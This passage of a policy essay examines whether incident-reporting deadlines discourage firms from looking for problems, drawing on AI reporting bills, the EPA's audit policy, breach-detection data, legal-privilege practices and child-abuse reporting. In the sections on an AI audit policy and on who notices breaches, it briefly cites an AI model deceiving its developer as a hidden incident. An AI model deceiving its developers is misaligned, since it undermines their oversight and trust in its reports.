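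The bill would give verifiers a reason to look hard for problems. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, and nobody could sue the verifier over a catastrophe unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. It is also unclear whether enough qualified and independent verifiers will exist. The bill would require an annual study of their numbers, capacity and independence.

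A verifier cannot read logs that a developer never kept, but it would have to report any material limits on its access, and it could report the missing logs as a weakness in its own right. The developer could not then hide its ignorance. Incidents that begin and end between reviews could still go unnoticed if the developer's own monitors missed them.

### Limits on using reports against the developer

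The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a broad safe harbour. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to public danger and for enforcing the reporting duty itself, so officials could use the discovery date in a report to show that the developer filed it late.

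The protection also covers communications and material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. It probably does not cover the logs, alerts and engineering analysis that led the developer to discover the incident, since those serve other purposes too. The bill preserves liability for the incident if somebody can prove it with information obtained independently of the report. A victim's lawyer could therefore demand the logs and use them in court.

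In the running example, the duty to report raised the cost of looking from 80 to 92.5. A perfect safe harbour for reports would bring it back only to 80, still above the 25 cost of not looking, because the investigation itself would still make the firm easier to catch. The EU Code's preamble states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a developer that already knows about an incident, but for the same reason it gives little help to one deciding whether to look.

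A safe harbour for the investigation itself would go further. Many American states adopted one for pollution in the 1990s. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reproduces a federal list showing that, by August 2001, 25 states had laws that kept some environmental audit documents out of court, and 21 offered some immunity from penalties. The federal government objected to what it called "secrecy and amnesty" policies. Keeping internal documents out of court may leave victims unable to prove their case if those documents are the only evidence of what went wrong.

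### The EPA's Audit Policy

The federal alternative was a discount on penalties. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, has reduced penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. The agency's penalties generally have two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other recovers the money that the firm saved by breaking the rules. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity part if the firm meets nine conditions:

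- it found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system;
- it found the violation voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law already required;
- it told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law requires it;
- it did so before a regulator would probably have learned of the violation anyway;
- it corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days;
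- it took steps to prevent a recurrence;
- it had no closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, and no pattern of them across its facilities in the past five;
- the violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement;
- it cooperated with the agency.

A firm that meets every condition except the one about audits gets a 75% reduction. The EPA also does not recommend criminal prosecution of firms that qualify, and it does not routinely ask for audit reports. It can still collect the money the firm saved.

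The discount has an awareness-triggered deadline of its own. The EPA starts the 21 days once any employee or agent of the facility has good objective grounds to think there may have been a violation. This trigger is broader than those in the state AI laws, because a possible violation is enough and the policy states whose knowledge counts. A firm that misses the deadline faces a milder consequence, since it loses the discount but does not incur an extra penalty.

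In the running example, the policy would not lead the firm to investigate. A firm that investigates already fixes the cheap fault. To earn a lower fine for the expensive fault, it would have to spend 150 on repairs, more than the 100 it expects to pay in fines if it keeps quiet. Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution instead lowers the fine for any firm that investigated, whether or not it repaired the fault. However, the model leaves out fines for past violations, which the real policy reduces.

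### What firms disclosed

The EPA presented the number of disclosures as a success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and colleagues checked what the violations were by coding the agency's paper files on disclosures from 1994 to 1999 and comparing them with its records of cases from normal enforcement.

| | Violations that firms disclosed | Violations from normal enforcement |
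|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine | $5,674 | $17,800 in the EPA's own proceedings; $527,236 in court cases |

The fines for disclosed violations are the amounts before any discount, so the policy's generosity does not explain the gap. Failures to notify local authorities about hazardous substances on site made up 58% of disclosures. Unauthorised discharges into water made up 11% of the violations in the EPA's own proceedings but 0.03% of those firms disclosed. Of the 600 disclosed violations the agency described in one newsletter, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

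The way the discount works may be part of the explanation. Let *x* be the share of the fine that the EPA waives and *p* the chance that it finds the violation on its own. A firm that discloses pays 1 − *x* of the fine, and a firm that stays silent expects to pay *p* of it, so disclosure is cheaper only if *x* is greater than 1 − *p*. If the chance of detection is 20%, the EPA must waive more than 80% of the fine. It often waives that much for a missing form, because the firm saved almost nothing by not filing it. GTE saved about $52,000, and the EPA waived its gravity penalty of $2.38 million, or 98% of the total fine. A company that has spent years without expensive pollution controls would still owe most of its fine.

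Pfaff and colleagues also considered other explanations. Companies already had to monitor and report many emissions under other laws, which may have left less for them to disclose voluntarily, but the EPA was still finding plenty of emissions violations itself. Some firms may also have confessed to minor violations to distract the agency from major ones. If so, the policy could do harm, because officials have to process the confessions instead of choosing their own targets. They could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

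The policy's conditions probably contributed too, since they exclude violations that caused serious harm. The figures also cover only what firms disclosed, not everything they found. If a firm found a bad leak, repaired it and told nobody, its audit was useful but does not appear in the data.

### What happened after firms disclosed

In a later study, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) give a more favourable picture. They examined Clean Air Act inspections from 1991 to 2003. They compared facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections and violations, and the same enforcement record, in each of the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed.

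In the five years after disclosure, inspections of these facilities were more than twice as likely to find no violations, relative to the matched group. In the full sample, the improvement was 70%. These figures must refer to odds, not probabilities, because 85% of all inspections already found no violations. For a facility with that average record, the chance of a clean inspection would rise from 85% to about 91% or 92%.

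Inspectors' goodwill may explain part of the improvement. Toffel and Short note that inspectors tend to cite fewer violations at firms they regard as cooperative, and disclosure may have made these firms seem cooperative. After the matched facilities disclosed, the EPA and state regulators also inspected them 21% less often. But *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), the published version of the study, found that firms that disclosed and committed to policing themselves also improved their environmental performance, so goodwill is less likely to explain the whole effect.

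These results are compatible with those of Pfaff and colleagues, because a firm can disclose a trivial violation and then run its factory better. But a company whose new managers had decided to take compliance seriously would probably have disclosed and improved even without the discount. Matching facilities on their past records cannot rule this out. Neither study measured whether the policy caused firms to start looking for violations when they otherwise would not have, and a safe harbour for AI developers would need to have that effect.

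### An audit policy for AI

If an AI regulator copied the EPA's conditions, the discount would not apply to most critical safety incidents, because they involve a death or an injury. It could apply when a model deceived its developer without hurting anyone or creating an imminent danger. Outsiders are unlikely to discover such incidents, so a discount could bring in information that the government would not otherwise get. But a developer could also send in dozens of trivial examples of model misbehaviour, as polluters may have done with missing forms.

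The condition that discovery must be voluntary would cause a further problem, because incidents found through legally required monitoring would not qualify for the discount. Each new duty to monitor would therefore narrow the safe harbour. Legislators could drop the condition, but they would then be rewarding developers for doing what the law already requires. Or they could require a basic level of monitoring and offer the discount only for incidents that a developer finds by going beyond it.

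A discount also works better when firms expect somebody to check on them. Toffel and Short, reviewing earlier research, report that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or prosecution. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short also concluded that watching firms works better than warning them in getting them to keep their promises to police themselves. No American agency yet routinely inspects how AI developers monitor their models, the way the EPA and the states inspect factories. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could do some of this inspection, but the bill's sections on reporting and verification offer no discount to a developer that finds an incident and reports it.

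## Whether reporting deadlines change how quickly breaches are found

If reporting deadlines discourage firms from looking for incidents, breaches should take longer to find, or detection times should improve more slowly, in places that introduce or shorten a deadline. Outsiders should also notice a larger share of breaches before the firm does. AI reporting laws are too new to test this, but companies have reported data breaches under deadlines for years. Even for data breaches, no published study seems to have isolated a deadline's effect on detection time. The evidence consists of long-run trends, a few before-and-after comparisons, and studies of other outcomes such as identity theft.

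### Detection times since 2011

The longest series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates intrusions into its clients' computer systems. Every year it publishes the median detection time, which it calls "dwell time". The median was 416 days in 2011, according to Proofpoint's *GDPR More Than Halves the Intrusion Duration of Cyber Attacks*, and SecurityWeek reports 205 days for 2014 and 21 for 2021. Google Cloud's *Mandiant Unveils M-Trends 2023 Report* (2023) put it at 16 days in 2022, and Fixed Intel reports 10 for 2023. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

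Reporting laws spread during the same period. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline began to apply in May 2018, every American state had a breach law by that year, and the SEC's rule for listed companies followed in 2023. Detection still became much faster, so any discouraging effect was too small to outweigh the factors speeding it up. But detection times might have fallen further without the deadlines.

The series covers only intrusions that Mandiant investigated. It leaves out organisations that handled an intrusion themselves, hired a competitor or never noticed anything. SecurityWeek objects that the series therefore gives little idea of what intruders are doing overall. The mix of clients and attackers also changes from year to year. Mandiant attributes the recent rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, and the median detection time for each was 122 days.

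The SEC's rule, which has applied since December 2023, is unlikely to have caused the rise that followed it. Mandiant's figures are worldwide and include many organisations that are not listed in the United States.

### Who notices breaches first

Mandiant also records how its clients first learned of an intrusion. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, has a separate column because the attackers have to tell the victim about the intrusion to get paid.

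| Who first alerted the organisation | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| Outsiders, such as the police | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Organisations themselves found more of the intrusions into their systems in 2025 than in 2024, whereas one would expect them to find fewer if they had stopped looking. The median time to detection was nine days when organisations found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders pointed it out, according to longform.social.

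These shares leave out incidents that nobody found, so they do not show how likely outsiders are to find an incident that a firm has missed. In the running example, a firm looks for incidents only if that chance exceeds 64%. For every 100 intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data, outsiders or attackers revealed 48. If another 27 went unnoticed by everyone, outsiders and attackers revealed 48 of the 75 that the organisations missed, or 64%. If more went unnoticed, the chance was lower, but nobody knows the true number. The chance is probably lower for AI incidents, because a model that deceives its developer does not reveal the incident, as an attacker does by sending a ransom note.

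### Why a shorter median can mean worse detection

Every series on detection time leaves out breaches that nobody found, so the median can rise even when detection improves. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies. Some of the intrusions are ransomware attacks, which the attackers reveal after five days, and the rest stay hidden until somebody finds them. If companies start finding hidden intrusions they would previously have missed, any long detection times among them enter the series and can raise its median.

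| Situation | Ransomware attacks | Hidden intrusions found | Median detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies search carefully | 40 | All 60, after 100 days | 100 days |
| Companies search less | 40 | 20 of 60, after 200 days | 5 days |
| Companies search carefully; ransomware is more common | 60 | All 40, after 100 days | 5 days |

When companies search less, they miss 40 intrusions and take twice as long to find the others, yet the median time to find an intrusion falls from 100 days to five. The median falls just as far if companies search as carefully as before but ransomware becomes more common.

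Both problems affect the real figures. The worldwide median dwell time fell from 56 days in 2019 to 24 in 2020. All About Security's *Global median dwell time drops below one month* reports that Mandiant credited both better detection and the surge in ransomware. Stuart McKenzie, then a Mandiant vice-president, told Computer Weekly that finding attacks several hundred days old was a good thing, although it "increases the dwell-time statistic". The median might therefore rise or fall if a deadline discouraged companies from looking for breaches.

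Some start dates are also unreliable. Mandiant reports that intrusions using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so they cannot see how such an intrusion began. If investigators use the earliest available trace as the start date, the companies with the fewest records will appear to have found their intrusions fastest.

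### Europe's 72-hour deadline

The GDPR is the closest match to the New York and Illinois AI laws because it also sets a 72-hour limit. Mandiant groups Europe, the Middle East and Africa into one region and reports separate medians for it, in days.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 78 | 56 | 24 | 21 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 177 | 54 | 66 | 48 |

The region's median fell by about 70% between 2018 and 2019, compared with 28% worldwide. PCrisk's *GDPR Responsible For Faster Uncovering of Hacking Victims* attributed the fall directly to the GDPR. If so, the law had the opposite of the effect that critics of awareness-triggered deadlines expect.

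However, the starting figure was unusually high. According to LineaEDP's *GDPR effetti positivi sulla sicurezza aziendale*, Mandiant's consultants thought the high figures of the previous two years came from old intrusions that organisations disclosed only after the GDPR took effect. Once organisations had dealt with this backlog, the median would have dropped even if they were finding new intrusions no faster.

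The consultants' explanation cannot account for the earlier of those two years. Infosecurity Magazine's *EMEA Attack Dwell Time Hits 175 Days* reported that the region's median was already 175 days in the 2017 figures. Those figures cover investigations that ended eight months before the GDPR applied. Mandiant's explanation at the time, according to ITWeb, was that national police forces had expanded their programmes for notifying victims and were uncovering old attacks. Organisations in the region that found intrusions themselves took a median of 24.5 days, so the long delays were mostly in cases where somebody else had to tell them, which fits Mandiant's explanation.

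The region's median then rose to 66 days in 2020, while the world's fell. Organisations found most of the region's intrusions themselves that year, but outsiders identified 62% in 2021, according to Communications Today's *The evolving global cyber threat landscape directly from the frontlines*. These changes fit neither a lasting improvement due to the GDPR nor a steady loss of interest in looking for breaches. The deadline was the same in both years, so something else must have caused such a large change in who found the intrusions.

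Even a clear change in 2018 in how quickly breaches were found could not have been attributed to the deadline alone, because the GDPR also brought in large fines and its duty to have the means of detecting breaches. At most, the European figures are evidence that a 72-hour deadline combined with a duty to detect does not noticeably slow detection. New York's law has the deadline but no equivalent duty.

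### Washington State's shorter deadline

Washington State's deadline change looks easier to study. HeraldNet's *You've been hacked* reported that the state cut the time for notifying consumers and the attorney general from 45 days to 30, effective 1 March 2020. The period runs from discovery, so the deadline is awareness-triggered. The attorney general's office collects a notice of every breach that affects more than 500 residents, whichever security company the victim uses. The notices don't cover smaller breaches or those that nobody found.

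The *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report* measures a breach's "life cycle", the time taken to detect it plus the time the organisation then takes to secure its systems. The average life cycle doubled from 139 days in 2018 to 277 in 2019, mostly because organisations took much longer to discover breaches. If the shorter deadline had taken effect a year earlier, critics could easily have blamed it for the increase.

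A few very old breaches can cause a jump of that size. HeraldNet's breakdown by industry adds up to 60 breaches in 2019, so four that each lasted about six years would be enough to raise the average from 139 days to 277. If there were no such cases the next year, the average would fall back, and the new deadline would seem to have sped up detection.

Several other things changed at about the same time as the deadline:

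- The law began to cover more types of personal information, so organisations had to report breaches that they could previously have kept to themselves.
- Notices had to include the dates of the breach and its discovery, if known, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report*. The data on detection time therefore became more complete just when the deadline changed.
- The number of reported breaches rose from 60 in 2020 to 280 in 2021, and 150 of the 280 involved ransomware, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *In the last year, businesses and agencies sent a record 6.3 million* (2021).
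- Attacks on Blackbaud and Accellion, two companies that handle data for hundreds of organisations, produced many notices about what were really only two incidents.
- In 2021 the office introduced an online form that made notices more accurate and complete, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2024).

Even without these changes, Washington has too few breaches for a study to detect a modest effect. Suppose detection times have a standard deviation of 300 days, which is plausible if a few breaches go unnoticed for years. With 60 breaches a year, chance alone would typically make the averages for two years differ by about 55 days, and a study would often miss an effect of less than about 150 days. Cutting the deadline by 15 days would probably change detection times by much less than that.

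A finding of no effect would also say little about a 72-hour deadline, which leaves far less time to investigate alerts.

### Studies that compare states

American states adopted breach laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, is better than comparing a single state before and after a change because it removes trends that affected the whole country, such as the growth of ransomware.

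Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used it to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Kesari (2024) describes the laws as largely meant to reduce identity theft. They could do so without changing detection, because people who learn that a thief has their details can freeze their credit or watch their accounts.

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches. A presentation of the research, *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023), describes a sample of 675 state-years from 2005 to 2019. The breach counts came from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group that compiles publicly known breaches.

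That result is compatible with almost any effect on how hard companies look for breaches. A breach law may lead companies to protect data better, which lowers the count of publicly known breaches, and to disclose breaches they would once have hidden, which raises it. If some companies look less, that also lowers the count. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and the public learns of 50. If a new law cuts breaches to 80 and companies disclose a larger share of them, the public could still learn of 50. The count would also stay at 50 if there were still 100 breaches and companies found fewer of them but disclosed a larger share of those they found.

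Ashraf, Jiang and Wang (2022) also used state laws in *Are there trade-offs with mandating timely disclosure of cybersecurity incidents?* Their question about timely disclosure is closer to this section's question, but a law can speed up disclosure without changing how long companies take to discover a breach.

### How long firms take to report

There is more official data on notification time. Organisations in the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's 72-hour limit after leaving the EU, report breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported late to ICO* found that 37% of 32,541 reports since 2019 missed the deadline. ITPro's *GDPR fines just 6% of the total cost of data breaches* describes an analysis of 99,460 breaches from April 2019 to December 2022, in which 40% took more than 72 hours to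 report and 18% took more than a week.

The larger total probably counts some breaches more than once. It averages about 6,600 a quarter, but organisations reported only 3,600 incidents in the last quarter of 2025, after a 16% rise over the year, according to LegalVision. The share of late reports is similar in both analyses, so double-counting probably does not affect it much.

The ICO's published data cannot show whether the deadline changed how quickly organisations find breaches, because it starts in 2019, after the deadline took effect, and does not give the date each breach began. Most of the incidents are also unlike a hidden intrusion. In 2025, 77% did not involve a cyberattack, and a typical example is an email sent to the wrong person. The late reports suggest that many organisations do not treat 72 hours as a strict limit. If so, the deadline gives them less reason to avoid finding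 breaches than a strict limit would.

American figures on notification can be misleading because some count the days from the breach rather than from its discovery. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) reports that, among California notices from 2020 to 2025 that gave the dates of the breach and of notification, only about 10% would have met a 30-day deadline. That figure reflects slow detection as well as slow reporting. A company that took 60 days to find a breach and told its customers five days later would miss that deadline, but would meet one that ran from discovery.

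People who call for shorter deadlines usually point to what happens after a breach is discovered. Washington's attorney general recommended cutting the limit to three days, mainly so that victims could protect themselves sooner. INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* reports the same recommendation from Foerderer, one of the researchers who found that companies announce breaches on busy news days. Foerderer wants to leave companies less room to choose the date. If a shorter deadline led companies to find breaches later, victims would lose some of the time they gained.

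### Discovery dates that firms may have falsified

Nearly all official data on detection time relies on the discovery date that companies report. A company facing a deadline has a reason to report a later date than the true one, which would make its detection time look longer and its notification time look shorter.

In a study summarised by HKU Business School, Lin and She looked for signs of this in 250 serious incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. They could not observe when managers really learned of an incident, so they examined when company insiders sold shares. Insider sales were unusually large in the 10 trading days before the reported discovery date, then returned to normal. Extra sales occurred before 24% of the incidents and averaged about $1 million. Similar companies that had never had an incident did not show the same increase. By selling early, the insiders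 avoided losses averaging 4.8% over the next 180 days.

The pattern suggests that some managers knew of incidents before the official discovery date, but it does not prove that their companies lied. An executive might have sold shares after hearing of an alert that staff had not yet confirmed, and the company could then honestly date its discovery to the confirmation. Lin and She also found that suspicious dates were more common when companies faced a disclosure deadline and when the incident was severe, and less common at companies with strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits.

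This is a serious problem for any study of deadlines. If reported detection times rose by a week after a state introduced a deadline, companies might be looking less carefully, or they might be finding breaches as quickly as before and misstating when they found them. Mandiant's figures may be less affected because its investigators examine the systems directly, but the figures also depend on what clients tell the investigators and which records survive.

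### A comparison that could isolate the deadline

A good study would compare organisations whose deadline changed with similar organisations whose deadline did not, before and after the change. Choosing them is hard because a retailer with customers in every state, for example, has to meet the shortest deadline among them, so a new law in one state may not affect it at all, or may affect its operations everywhere. The study would need organisations whose records come almost entirely from one state, such as local clinics and school districts.

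California may offer such a test. In 2026 it replaced its requirement to notify people in "the most expedient time possible" with a 30-day limit. National companies already faced 30-day limits in Colorado, Florida, Maine and Washington, so the change matters most for organisations that operate mainly in California. Some of the necessary data exists. Bitsight's *From months to minutes* (2022) drew on more than 12,000 publicly disclosed incidents from 2019 to 2022, and its records typically include the dates when an incident occurred, was discovered and was disclosed.

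Researchers would have to analyse ransomware separately, check discovery dates against internal records, and find a way to count the breaches that companies missed. One option is to study a software flaw that criminals used against many organisations at about the same time. If outside scans could show which organisations had intruders in their systems, researchers could include those that never noticed.

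Simulated attacks would solve more of these problems. Companies already hire testers to break into their systems, and Mandiant recommends measuring how long security staff take to notice. The testers know exactly when the attack began and can count the attacks that nobody detected. If a regulator arranged the same tests in two states, before and after one of them shortened its deadline, the results might look like this:

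| Share of simulated attacks detected within 30 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| State that shortened its deadline | 60% | 55% |
| State that did not | 60% | 70% |

If detection fell by five percentage points in the first state and rose by 10 in the second, the estimated effect of the shorter deadline would be a loss of 15 points. To attribute that loss to the deadline, researchers would have to rule out other changes that affected only one state, such as new fines or a new duty to monitor. They would also have to keep companies from knowing when a test was coming, because the companies might search harder just for the test.

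## Whether firms avoid knowledge or only avoid recording it

A firm may report an incident late, or never report it, because it didn't search for incidents, didn't investigate an alert, didn't write down what it found, or delayed deciding that the incident was reportable. Strategic ignorance covers only the first two, because a firm that keeps no record or postpones a decision already knows what happened.

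The table shows each kind of conduct in the first section's hypothetical death case, where the alert came on day 20 and an analyst formed a reasonable belief on day 25.

| Conduct | In the hypothetical death | What the firm knows | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not searching | The developer has no monitor | Nothing | A duty to monitor, which auditors check |
| Not investigating an alert | Nobody opens the alert | That something may be wrong | A time limit for checking alerts |
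| Not writing findings down | The analyst tells a lawyer by phone and writes nothing | What happened, though outsiders can't easily prove it | A duty to keep records, perhaps with limits on their use in court |
| Delaying the decision | Managers keep postponing the meeting with the lawyers | What happened | A trigger that depends on the facts, not on the firm's conclusion |

A remedy for one kind of conduct may not affect another. For example, a duty to keep logs does not make a committee meet sooner.

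The evidence is strongest that firms avoid writing findings down. Some firms clearly don't search for problems either, but it is much less clear that reporting duties are the reason. The evidence that firms deliberately ignore alerts or postpone decisions comes mostly from individual cases that have other explanations.

### Findings that nobody writes down

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. After an attack, a company's outside lawyers often hire the investigators who work out how the intruders got in. Communications with lawyers and documents prepared for a lawsuit are generally confidential, so the company hopes its opponents in court will never see the findings.

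That hope weakened in 2020, when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing it. Many lawyers responded by making sure no report was written. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer said that three quarters of investigations had produced a written report before the ruling, but at most a quarter now did. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

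The lawyers acted mainly out of fear of litigation, not of reporting deadlines. One said it was easier to tell the other side "I'm sorry, we don't have one" than to fight over a report in court. Some also worried that written findings could lead to a regulator's investigation or a refused insurance claim. Schwarcz and colleagues think the lawyers exaggerate the danger, since most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit. They also suspect that some law firms emphasise confidentiality because it brings them business.

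A company that hears the findings by phone still knows them, so the reporting deadline runs as usual. But an official who later asks when the company learned of them may find no record of the date. The company can also lose the knowledge itself. Lawyers often limited discussions to a few decision-makers, and some asked technical staff to leave a call once the staff had supplied the facts. Those staff then had no written findings to consult when they repaired the system or asked for a larger budget.

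The worst incidents were the least likely to produce a report. Several lawyers said they would avoid a report if the company's security had been very poor or if a lawsuit was likely. One lawyer ordered full reports only when an attack had affected nobody outside the company. The reports that exist therefore overrepresent well-run companies.

This caution can also limit what a company finds out. Investigators hesitated to suggest tests the lawyers hadn't requested, and one warned that short-lived evidence could disappear while they waited for a lawyer's approval. The company knows it was attacked, but it may never learn how far the intruders got.

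The interviews offer much less support for the idea that companies avoid looking for weaknesses. Most lawyers expected that a court would make a company hand over security assessments from before an attack. Fear of such disclosure discourages the firm in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model from investigating, but most interviewees thought this deterrent was more theoretical than real, because preventing an attack is worth far more than keeping a damaging document out of court. Some lawyers disagreed, and some toned the assessments down. One asked investigators to leave a terrible assessment as a draft. An AI developer might weigh the risks differently if the harm would fall mostly on other people.

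Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They did not speak to companies' in-house lawyers, who might have given other reasons. The study also mostly concerns attacks that companies had already discovered, so it would not reveal whether a company kept its monitoring weak to avoid discovering attacks.

Companies write findings down when they have to. One lawyer described preparing a separate document because the GDPR and HIPAA often require a record of what an investigation found. The payment card industry requires a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the results with the industry. Schwarcz and colleagues would go further. They would keep a company's response to an attack out of court but require the company to disclose standard forensic evidence, which software might collect automatically.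 They would not extend this protection to security work done before an attack, because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure distorts that work.

### Alerts that nobody follows up

The retailer Target is a well-known example of a company that ignored an alert. In late 2013 its security software detected the program thieves were using to steal card data. Staff in India passed the warning to headquarters in Minneapolis, but nobody there stopped the theft. Target removed the program about two weeks later, after the Justice Department contacted the company. By then the thieves had taken details of about 40 million cards.

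Target said its staff had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. Nothing suggests they were trying to avoid a reporting deadline, and the mistake was expensive for the company. Security teams receive many false alarms, so overwork and poor judgment can look the same as strategic ignorance to an outsider.

Internal records could help show whether a firm neglects alerts deliberately. Suppose a company checks alerts about theft of its own money within an hour but takes a week over equally serious alerts about customers' data. If only the data alerts can start a legal deadline, the difference would be suspicious. No published study seems to have made this comparison, so deliberate neglect is still only inferred from firms' incentives.

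### Delayed decisions under the securities rule

Listed American companies have four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding that it is material, so they could gain time by delaying that decision. Public filings rarely show whether they did. The rule requires companies to describe the timing of the incident, but does not specifically require them to say when they discovered it or when they decided it was material. Researchers therefore cannot reliably use the filings to measure the time between discovery and decision.

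Three filings from 2024 illustrate the difficulty.

| Company | Learned of the attack | Filed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 7 |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | 12 December 2023 | 24 January 2024 | 43 |
| AT&T | 19 April 2024 | 12 July 2024 | 84 |

AT&T took the longest to disclose, but the Justice Department had twice determined that it should delay. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said in its filing that the attack had not materially affected its operations. If it never decided that the attack was material, the four-day deadline never started, and the 43 days do not show that it decided late. Microsoft had not found a material effect either.

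The SEC made the filings harder to compare in May 2024, when a senior official asked companies to use a different section of the form for attacks they had not judged material. Companies can now voluntarily disclose an attack there before deciding whether it is material, so a fall in filings under the four-day rule would not mean that companies were stalling. Companies also file updates on the same incident, so the total number of filings is higher than the number of attacks reported.

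A company can also avoid a finding of materiality by treating related events separately. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid support workers abroad to copy customers' data. In the preceding months, its monitoring had caught workers looking at data without a business reason, and it had dismissed them. It concluded that the episodes were part of one campaign only after an extortionist emailed it on 11 May, and it disclosed the breach within days. Coinbase may not have seen the connection earlier, but a firm that prefers not to connect its incidents can keep each one below the reporting threshold without postponing any decision.

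The evidence that companies delay the materiality decision on purpose is weak, even though the four-day rule gives them a reason to. Lin and She's data on insiders' share sales ended in 2021, before the rule existed, and they studied the date of discovery rather than the materiality decision.

### A duty to report without a duty to search

American law on child sexual abuse material is close to a direct test of strategic ignorance. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, an online service that has actual knowledge of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that passes reports to the police. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of technology firms' disclosures, explains that the service does not have to look for the material.

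NCMEC received 21.2 million reports from firms in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. It would have received few if such a duty generally stopped firms from looking. However, only just over 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report did so, and five of them sent over three quarters of the reports. By the end of the year, 78 companies had chosen to use NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints, which lets them recognise known images automatically.

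The differences between companies are very large. Most of the 2025 figures below come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. The figures for Google and Apple come from Heat Initiative (2026), a group that campaigns for Apple to detect more child sexual abuse material.

| Company | Reports to NCMEC, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million |
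| TikTok | Over 3.6 million |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million |
| Google | Over 1 million |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 |
| X.AI | Over 135,000 |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 |
| Apple | Fewer than 300 |

NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that these figures do not measure how much abuse takes place on each service. The type of product explains some of the differences. People on a social network may share the same file thousands of times, and only 28% of the videos companies reported in 2025 were unique. A storage service, where most people keep files for themselves, should produce fewer reports. But Google also stores people's files, and Heat Initiative notes that even eBay and Spotify reported more than Apple.

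Encryption explains much of the fall in Meta's reports. In December 2023 Meta began encrypting private messages by default so that only the sender and recipient could read them. NCMEC recorded about 7 million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023 and attributed most of the fall to Meta's encryption, according to IBTimes UK. Meta's total fell further, from 30.6 million reports in 2023 to nearly 11 million in 2025, but NCMEC had meanwhile begun letting companies combine reports about the same viral material.

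Encryption does not explain Apple's low numbers nearly as well. iDrop News' *West Virginia Sues Apple, Alleging iCloud is a ‘Safe Haven’ for CSAM* reports that Apple scanned only its email service, not the photos and files customers stored on iCloud, even though those were not end-to-end encrypted. Apple has offered such encryption for photos since December 2022, but only as an option. It could therefore have scanned many of the photos it stored in 2023, when it made just 267 reports.

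Apple also had reason to believe that the material was on its services. Heat Initiative describes a 2020 message in which an Apple executive, Eric Friedman, told a colleague that Apple was the "greatest" platform for distributing it. Police in England and Wales linked Apple to 337 recorded cases of child abuse images in the year to March 2023, according to thetimes.gr, citing data obtained by the children's charity NSPCC. Some of these cases involved iMessage and FaceTime, whose contents Apple generally cannot see. But even a strong general suspicion does not create a duty to report, because it is not actual knowledge of a particular image.

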